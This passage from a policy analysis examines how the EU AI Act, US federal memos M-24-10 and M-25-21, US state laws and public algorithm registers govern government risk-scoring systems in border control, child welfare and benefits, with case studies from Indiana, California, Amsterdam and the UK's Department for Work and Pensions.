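The courts' reasoning suits research on a new battery better than research on a lie detector. Results usually appear after the funder has spent the money, when it is too late to debate whether to start the project, and researchers tend to publish what worked. The ethics and legal reports were among the few papers written while the project could still have changed course. However, companies might refuse to join public research if rivals could read their methods halfway through, and reviewers may write more frankly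 in private.

The AI Act would have changed little. The laboratory test would still be exempt as development work. Annex III treats lie detectors used in border control as high-risk, so the border trials would now need approval under Article 60. The Act does not ban such lie detectors, because its ban on inferring people's emotions covers only workplaces and schools. Both the trials and any later deployment would be registered in a non-public part of the EU database.

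### Whether control should start earlier

The best reason to exempt research is that most harm comes from use, and heavier rules would discourage the testing that reveals a bad model. Agencies might instead buy finished products without measuring their errors. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) already considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real. Extending those demands to research would make her objection much stronger.

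Supporters of earlier control can argue that research itself harms privacy, as critics of the English homicide prediction project did, and that a project is hard to give up after investing in it. After three years and €4.5 million, a project like iBorderCtrl has staff, partners and a prototype that needs a user, so the discussion has moved from whether to build the system to how to use it.

Earlier control does not require licensing research. When a funder signs a grant for a system that would score or judge people, it could publish the ethics conditions and the test result that would end the project, without revealing how the technology works. For iBorderCtrl, the funder might have published a requirement that the lie detector beat experienced border guards in a laboratory test with several hundred people before any trial at a border.

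## United States rules for pilots and high-impact AI

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Federal agencies instead follow a memorandum from the White House budget office, which since April 2026 has required them to test and assess their most consequential AI systems or stop using them. Pilots are exempt if they meet four conditions, which leave agencies a lot of discretion. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, but states and counties run child protection and many benefit programs, often with federal money. For example, it does not apply to the federally funded pilot that Indiana began in September 2026 to match foster children with families.

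### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024 under President Biden. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In April 2025, President Trump's administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which combines the two categories into "high-impact AI".

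The White House (2025) presented the change as an end to "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that much of the old policy survived, including testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waivers.

The 2025 version dropped some of the 2024 version's protections. According to the National Law Review, the 2024 version had extra practices for rights-impacting AI to address fairness and algorithmic discrimination. Agencies also had to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them opt out. Under the 2025 version, agencies must still record possible effects on civil rights and plan how to reduce unlawful discrimination, but the minimum practices no longer include notice or an opt-out.

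The 2024 list of presumed rights-impacting uses included risk assessments about protecting children and matching them with adoptive families. The 2025 list mentions neither. The omission had little direct effect, because federal agencies rarely make such decisions, but it removed a standard that states could have copied.

The exemption for pilots is new. The National Law Review describes only two exclusions from the 2024 practices, one for evaluating a product before buying it and one for using AI solely to carry out the required risk management. Neither covered a trial that affects real decisions.

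### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to housing, jobs and critical government services. A system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision.

The phrase "principal basis" is still open to interpretation. A score that a caseworker reads alongside a thick file may be one influence among many. If the memorandum covered counties, Allegheny County's high-risk notice would probably qualify as a principal basis, because it leads to an investigation unless a supervisor objects. Douglas County's score might not, because caseworkers mostly explained it away when it conflicted with their own judgment. An agency has to classify its system before launch, but it can't know how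 heavily staff will rely on a score until they have used it.

Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact. They include deciding who is eligible for benefits, detecting fraud in government services, allocating care under public insurance, and assessing individuals' risk for law enforcement. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

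The memorandum does not cover basic or applied research unless the purpose is to develop a particular AI application for agency use. A federal project like England's homicide prediction study might therefore be covered from the start, since one of that study's aims was to improve existing risk assessments. But the minimum practices would apply only if the scores became a principal basis for decisions.

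### The seven minimum practices

An agency must follow seven practices for each high-impact use:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results expected in real use and plan how to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and effects on rights |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for harm, faults and changed conditions |
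| Training | Teach staff to interpret the results and manage the risks |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeal | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The impact assessment must compare the system with the agency's existing process, a comparison Canada's questionnaire largely leaves out. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. This reviewer can raise concerns but cannot block the system. An official must also sign to accept the risk.

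Agencies also have to test systems whose code and data they cannot see. They can send queries and observe the answers, or give the vendor test cases and obtain the results. This rule is better than those in many of the US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, which bought systems even though vendors had withheld test results.

The memorandum sets no minimum precision and no limit on wrong flags, and it does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly flagged by a federal system would have to rely on another law in court.

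### The four conditions for a pilot

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants to try a fraud score on new claims in one region. It does not have to follow the seven practices in full if it meets four conditions.

First, the pilot must be "of limited scale and duration". The memorandum sets no maximum, so the agency could argue that two years and 50,000 claims are limited. The EU's AI Act allows six months, with one extension of the same length.

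The agency's chief AI officer must also certify that the pilot may go forward, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. The officer can refuse, but is also responsible under the memorandum for promoting AI in the agency. The memorandum does not specify what evidence the officer must see before certifying, or expressly require the agency to publish the certification.

The third condition is that people who "may interact with the AI" can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. It is unclear whether this covers claimants, who may never know that the AI exists, or only the employees who open the score. Even if claimants are covered, the agency could argue that an opt-out is impossible because dishonest people would use it. If the agency does offer claimants an opt-out, they will have more control during the pilot than after deployment,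 when the minimum practices don't require one.

Finally, the agency must apply the minimum practices "where practicable". Testing the score on old claims is nearly always practicable, and so is an appeal, since most benefit programs already have one. An agency would therefore have little reason to skip practices, but one in a hurry could still skip many and record that they were not practicable.

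### Waivers and the duty to stop

An agency can also ask its chief AI officer to waive one or more practices for a particular system. The officer must conclude in writing, after a risk assessment of that system, that following the practices would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary with its reasons.

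As written, the rules therefore make a waiver harder to obtain and more public than a pilot certification. An agency that wants to avoid the minimum practices has a reason to call its system a pilot for as long as it plausibly can.

If a high-impact system does not comply and has no exemption or waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following the practices.

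### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. It reported that some had complied, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified systems or still had requirements to complete, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an online edition of the 2025 federal list of AI uses, includes 445 uses that agencies classed as high-impact. Another 110 fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but the agencies decided that they were not. Agencies' own judgments therefore exempted about one in five of these 555 uses from the minimum practices. Many of those judgments may be right, since a tool that sorts mail in a benefits office is not a principal basis for any decision. But agencies also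 have an incentive to reclassify a system, because doing so takes much less work than testing it.

There seem to be no government-wide totals for pilots run under the exemption, waivers, or systems that agencies shut down because of the rules. Agencies must report their waivers, so someone could in principle add these up. The government's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats this requirement. Counting pilots would be harder, because the public list shows which uses are at the pilot stage but not necessarily which ones relied on the exemption.

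### Federal money for state systems

The memorandum applies to agencies of the federal executive branch. Its legal definition of an agency excludes the government of the District of Columbia, which is one of the ten winners of the 2026 child-welfare grants. The memorandum also covers AI that others use on behalf of a federal agency, but a state that scores families for its own decisions is probably not acting on a federal agency's behalf, even if federal money paid for the model.

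Federal policy also encourages states to adopt these tools. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on foster care, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*. It directs the government to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children and direct federal funds. It also calls for a yearly scorecard of states' performance, including how well they match children with carers and reduce the number of placements that break down.

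The clause on predictive tools sets no standard for testing them. *The Administration's new child welfare Executive Order raises critical question*, from the advocacy group Children's Rights, objects that the order gives little detail on how its reforms will be funded or carried out. *What Trump's Executive Order on Foster Care Gets Wrong and Right*, from the conservative think tank AEI, welcomes the technology and dismisses claims that predictive tools cause racial disparities. Allegheny County's results give AEI's view some support, but they come from screening hotline calls, not choosing foster homes.

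The federal government could have made M-25-21's practices a condition of its grants. ACF's call for applications does not mention the memorandum, but it does set useful conditions. States must monitor their models, review the thresholds, involve families in design and oversight, and explain how staff can override a score. The Children's Bureau, the part of ACF that runs the grants, reviews and approves the planning stages before a state begins implementation.

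These conditions would not necessarily stop a bad model. The call does not require a minimum level of accuracy, an outside evaluator, notice to families or a result that would end the project. Reviewers could award up to 120 points, including 40 for the applicant's experience and capacity, 10 for its evaluation plan and a bonus of 10 for joining, or promising to join, a federal campaign to find more foster homes. Before anyone knew whether key parts of the project worked, applicants also had to explain how they would keep those parts going after the grant ran out.

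Another condition could discourage some testing for bias. The call asks for experience in reducing bias, but it also bans, as far as the law allows, spending on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. A state might reasonably wonder if it can use grant money to measure whether its model makes more mistakes about Black families.

ACF chose the ten winners from 21 applications, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. ACF's head, Alex Adams, said all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". Under M-25-21, however, a system can be high-impact even if a person makes the decision.

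### Indiana's matching pilot

The Indiana Department of Child Services will receive a grant of about $600,000 over three years. In its August 2026 announcement, *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), the department said the money would support "predictive risk models", staff training and evaluation, but did not mention matching children with foster families. By December, the department planned to use an algorithm that looks for patterns in successful placements and uses them to suggest families for other children, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Staff and foster parents would see the results, and staff could override them.

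Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living outside their homes in October 2026, and the number of foster homes had been falling faster than the number of children. In 2025, 228 children stayed in one of the department's offices for more than 23 hours. At one nonprofit that places children for the state, staff search for homes by hand in a large spreadsheet.

An ordinary searchable database might solve part of that problem. Prediction is harder, partly because the target variable is difficult to define. The department could count a placement as successful if it lasts, but a child may stay in an unhappy home because there is nowhere else to go, or leave a good one to return to their parents.

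The records also show only how children fared with the families that staff chose for them. If staff have sent most teenagers to experienced foster parents, there will be few cases for predicting how teenagers would do with new ones. The algorithm might then recommend the same kind of placement because it has little data on any other.

There is also a limit to how much better matches could ease the shortage of foster homes. If six children need a home tonight and four homes have room for one child each, even a perfect ranking leaves two children without a home. Over time, though, more foster parents might continue if placements lasted longer.

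The state calls the project a pilot, but it is still developing the algorithm. The department's chief of staff, Harmony Gist, said that internal policies protecting confidential information currently limit its use of AI, though she expects to use AI "in some capacity" within the three years. Several bodies and rules could affect what happens before then:

| Rule or reviewer | Role in the Indiana project |
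|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Does not apply |
| Children's Bureau | Approves the planning stages and monitors the project |
| Federal grant rules | Require reports twice a year and allow penalties for breaking the terms |
| Research-ethics rules | Require the state to submit a form, which it can use to claim an exemption |
| Federal foster care law | Forbids delaying or denying a placement because of race |
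| Indiana's Management Performance Hub | Reviews state agencies' planned use of AI |
| The department's own policies | Limit the use of AI with confidential information |

*Indiana State Agencies Expand Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Ford, 2026) describes the Hub's role in reviewing planned AI. The Children's Bureau has the clearest power to hold the project back, but it is also running the program to show that such tools can spread nationally. ACF argues that counties have already tested promising uses and that states should now scale them up. The strongest county evidence comes from randomized trials of risk scores for maltreatment reports, so Indiana will have to find out for itself whether matching works.

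The rule on race could be especially important. Past staff may have preferred to place children with families of the same race, and an algorithm trained on their choices could repeat that preference by using neighborhood or language as a proxy, even if the department removes race from the data. The department would have to check the algorithm's suggestions for this preference, regardless of the grant's restrictions on diversity research.

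### State laws on AI in benefits

Few states have laws specifically on AI in public benefits, but some have broader laws on government AI that could cover it. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to assess an AI system's likely impact before introducing it. A 2024 Maryland law requires agencies to list and assess high-risk systems. Texas, which also won a child-welfare grant, passed a law in 2025 calling for minimum standards for government AI that makes or largely controls consequential decisions. In other states, much depends on governors' orders, technology offices' policies and agencies' own rules.

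In January 2026, Indiana case managers began using an algorithm, interRAI, to help determine who qualifies for certain Medicaid waivers, which can pay for care at home instead of in an institution. By October, the state was reviewing the assessments amid scrutiny of the tool (Klemann, 2026, *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool*). If a federal agency used AI to allocate care this way, the use would be presumed high-impact under M-25-21 and need testing before launch. The memo does not apply to Indiana's tool, although the federal government pays a large share of Medicaid's costs. It might not cover the tool even if a federal agency used it, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow human-written rules.

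People who lose benefits have older protections. Federal law gives Medicaid applicants and recipients the right to a hearing when a state refuses or cuts their care. In 2016 a federal court ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that Idaho had violated disabled people's right to due process by using an unreliable formula to set their care budgets. Such cases can force a state to fix a tool, but only after the tool has harmed people and some of them have found a lawyer.

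### How much freedom a pilot needs

The argument for lighter rules is that agencies run pilots to learn what they cannot know in advance. Amsterdam, for instance, discovered the renewed bias in its welfare model only through a live pilot. If a small trial requires as much work as full deployment, agencies may run fewer trials or deploy without one. The federal government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, has blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

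The opposing argument is that a pilot can harm an individual as much as deployment can. Suppose a fraud score flags 2% of claims and 60% of its flags are wrong. It would wrongly flag 240 people in a pilot with 20,000 claims, and 12,000 people if used on a million claims. The pilot does far less harm in total, but each claimant has the same 1.2% chance of a wrong flag, and a family that loses its income for three months is harmed just as much in either case.

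Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different safeguards. An agency cannot fully describe a system's real-world effects until it has tried the system, so a pilot can reasonably start with an incomplete impact assessment. Appeals, human review and quick correction of mistakes protect each person, and they cost less when fewer people are involved. The exemption would be easier to defend if it required those protections in every pilot that affects someone's benefits or family, and if each certification included an end date and the results that would stop the trial.

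## Public registers of government algorithms

A public register could let people question a risk model before an agency uses it on them. The Netherlands, Britain, Canada, the US federal government and California each have one, but none reliably lists systems that early. Britain requires an entry only once a tool reaches the pilot stage. California's agencies at first reported no high-risk systems, although the state's prisons had scored inmates for years. Entries also tend to leave out how often a system is wrong.

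### Five registers compared

| Register | Legal force | Stage covered | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Apparently government policy, not a general legal duty | Includes some systems in development | At least several hundred |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Government policy, compulsory for central government | From the pilot stage | 125 in April 2026 |
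| Canada's federal AI register | Government policy | Includes systems in development | More than 400 at launch in November 2025 |
| US federal inventories | Law and White House policy | Yearly list, including systems not yet in a pilot | Well over 1,300 in the 2025 list |
| California's high-risk inventory | State law | Yearly list, starting with proposals | 8 in June 2026 |

California has a clear legal duty that starts at the earliest stage, but its list is by far the shortest. This is partly because the list covers only high-risk systems, while the US and Canadian lists also include office software.

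Dutch, British and Californian entries all describe a system's purpose, its data, the role of staff and the risks. California also asks which alternatives the agency considered and how people can contest a result. Canada's entries are shorter summaries. The US list includes questions about testing and appeals only for some deployed uses.

Britain's rules apply to government departments and other national bodies that deal with the public. Police forces and local councils may publish records but do not have to, so the West Midlands violence model would not have needed one. The US list leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and California's leaves out the courts and the University of California. California's law also does not cover counties, which run child protection there.

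The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets the start of British agencies' duty to publish a record at the pilot stage, when a tool may already affect people. The standard's official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), tells agencies to publish a record when they pilot or deploy a tool, but then says that only records for tools in full production will appear publicly. Officials keep earlier records internally. The Ministry of Justice therefore did not have to list its homicide prediction project, which campaigners found through information requests.

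Britain enforces the duty mainly through its approval of technology spending. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department with a large or risky project must explain how it will publish a record, but the government will not automatically reject a project without one. Even this weak requirement seems to have helped. Britain launched the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government in 2024. All but nine of the 125 records came out after the start of 2025, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

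### What the Smart Check entry tells a citizen

The Dutch Algorithm Register contains a fairly detailed entry from Amsterdam on Smart Check, the city's abandoned model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. An applicant can learn that the model scored every application using information about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The entry also explains that staff could still investigate an application the model had not flagged. It links to the data protection assessment and gives an email address for questions.

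The entry omits the model's error rates, its threshold, the number of people it scored and how an applicant could contest a flag. The city marked the model "out of use" but did not add the pilot's results or the reason for stopping. The entry still says the city will decide after the pilot whether the new method is better, although someone edited it in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman made that decision.

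The entry is also misleading. In it, the city still claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selects applications better than staff do. Those claims may have been reasonable after the tests on past applications, but the live pilot contradicted them. Someone who read only the register would probably conclude that Amsterdam had dropped a fair and effective model. Two more sentences would have corrected this and been useful to other cities considering a similar model.

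### How California missed its own systems

A 2023 state law requires the California Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose. For the first list, the department emailed 204 agencies and 198 replied. None reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

The news site CalMatters found this surprising because the corrections department had reported using software to predict prisoners' behavior after release. The employment department's fraud detection system had also paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last days of 2020, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*.

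The second list, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), includes six systems in use. Three are prison and parole tools, including one that predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. Two help the California State University catch cheating, and the sixth looks for fraud in unemployment claims. The prisons had used COMPAS, one of the listed tools, for at least a decade.

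The legal definition partly explains the omission. A system is high-risk if its score or recommendation helps with, or replaces, a human decision that has a "legal or similarly significant effect". The law gives housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples, but an agency could easily read them as a complete list. The list does not include unemployment benefits, and the employment department had to add its own category in 2026.

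That reading cannot explain why the prison tools were missing, since the law names criminal justice. They were more likely missing because agencies classified their own systems and nobody checked. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said that interpreting the law was up to the agencies and that he knew only what they reported, according to CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*.

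For the second list, the technology department interviewed the agencies that had reported high-risk systems. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems. Most of these withdrawals look reasonable, such as those of a tool for analyzing bills and a camera system with its AI features turned off. But the department's published method does not include interviews with agencies that reported nothing, which is where any missing systems would be, so the new check is much better at removing entries than at finding omissions.

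One of the interview questions could also have led the department to leave out systems. It asked whether staff used a system's output for an immediate decision or as part of a broader review. Most risk scores are part of a broader review, but the law explicitly covers systems that only assist a person.

The new entries contain useful facts. A prisoner can learn that the highest score for reoffending bars them from the state's community reentry programs. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so an appeal must go to the county that supplied the criminal record. The entry on unemployment fraud is weaker because the employment department says it monitors false positives but gives no figures. The department also describes what it would do if it detected bias, but gives no test results.

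A yearly list can also reveal a project too late, after it has been abandoned. In spring 2025 a California State University campus began developing a chatbot to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. The university dropped it that October, but it didn't appear on the list until the following June, and the entry gave no reason for the decision. The state did better with a tool that checks cannabis packaging for designs that appeal to children. It listed that tool during development and reported that staff had compared its results with inspectors' judgments on hundreds of images.

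### The British benefits department's live test

In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told Parliament about a limited live test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age. The department said staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

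Staff check whether a selected claim is correct in a "targeted case review". The department expected about 30% of these reviews to find something wrong, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review* by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), so about seven in ten people reviewed would have a correct claim. To justify its use, the new model would have to select incorrect claims at a clearly higher rate.

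A live test on real claims is a pilot, so the department should have published a record unless an exemption applied. It does not appear to have done so by the time the test was reported. In April 2025 a minister had said the department was preparing records for existing tools and for others it might deploy in future (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)), a commitment that went beyond what the policy required.

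Only weeks earlier, in October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked in Parliament how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups, such as those defined by age or race. The department answered that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This may be accurate, because a case review checks for honest mistakes as well as fraud. But the department also mentioned the expansion of targeted case reviews without mentioning a model, so a reader was unlikely to guess that a model was already selecting cases for review, or was about to.

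No bias test of the new model seems to be public. The department has published one for an older model, which it has used since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, loans people can take while they wait for their first payment. That test cannot show whether the new model is fair, because the two models have different tasks.

DWP's fairness assessment of the older model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination". But Trendall reports that the assessment also found that the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, and that those referrals were less likely to be correct.

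The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. Staff rejected the same share of referred requests from each group, so non-UK nationals were more likely to face a needless check. The department promised to retrain the model. Age was the only protected characteristic the department could fully test for, because it held too little data on the others.

DWP's public record for the older model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, came out in December 2025, more than four years after the model went into use. Reassuringly, it states that staff do not know whether a request came from the model or from a random control group, and that wrongly flagged applicants typically wait one extra day for their money.

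The DWP withheld 17 fields of the record, including the model's name and how often it is used. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch estimates that the model profiles about a million people a year (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). The record's main performance figure is that the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud, which is hard to interpret without a base rate. If 2% of randomly chosen requests are fraudulent, 94% of the model's flags are wrong, but if 20% are fraudulent, 40% of the flags are wrong.

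DWP disclosed the most useful figure in a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The public record omits this figure and credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in this kind of fraud.

### Reasons for withholding detail

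Governments worry most that fraudsters will use a record to avoid detection. For example, a dishonest claimant who knew that a model flags claims above a certain rent could report a slightly lower figure. This is a good reason to withhold exact inputs and thresholds, but not error rates. A fraudster gains little from knowing that the model is wrong more often about people over 35, because they cannot easily change their age.

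DWP now seems to share this view. It once withheld its fairness analysis, arguing that publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. It later published an assessment.

The second concern is security, since technical details might help someone attack a system. The British guidance states that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence" and that if a general description could endanger a system, the system probably has faults that need fixing. Agencies can still leave out details of a system's design.

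Vendors also want to protect trade secrets. Under the British policy, agencies should tell suppliers about the register before they bid, and companies selling tools that affect the public should accept this much openness. An agency has far more influence before signing a contract than after. Most of the register's questions concern how the agency uses the tool, which is not the vendor's secret.

British departments decide for themselves which details to withhold from the register, using the exemptions in freedom of information law. A person refused information under that law can complain to a regulator. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework" because the register has no such complaints route.

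Departments can use the register's policy and information law to justify each other. The policy does not require departments to publish anything that information law allows them to withhold. The Department for Work and Pensions cited that policy in a case before the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's information regulator, while defending its refusal to release details of its records. Letting the ICO review the register's exemptions would be a simple improvement.

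There is a better argument for keeping very early ideas private, since many never reach a pilot and publishing each one could alarm people about systems that nobody will build. But this does not justify silence once an agency has chosen a start date for a pilot. The agency could then publish a short entry with the group affected, the planned dates and the official in charge. According to the guidance, most British teams need only three to five hours to write a full record once they have the information, so the work is not a serious obstacle.

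### Do registers change decisions?

Researchers know more about what registers contain than about who reads them. The Global Partnership on AI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) surveys registers around the world. Arriagada and Garrido's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) examines those of Chile, the European Union and Britain. No study seems to have shown that a register entry led an agency to change or stop a system.

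The British guidance expects journalists, campaigners and other public bodies to be the main readers of the detailed fields. This seems realistic, since an applicant for an emergency loan is unlikely to search a government website for the model that will assess the application. A register therefore depends on organizations with the time and knowledge to notice what is missing. In California, journalists could challenge the empty list because they already knew about systems that belonged on it.

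Parliamentary pressure has had clearer effects in Britain. After the Public Accounts Committee criticized how little DWP had done to understand the impact of machine learning, the department committed to publishing its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). The committee could require officials to answer questions, which a reader of the register cannot do. A complete register would still help the committee, which can only ask about systems it has heard of.
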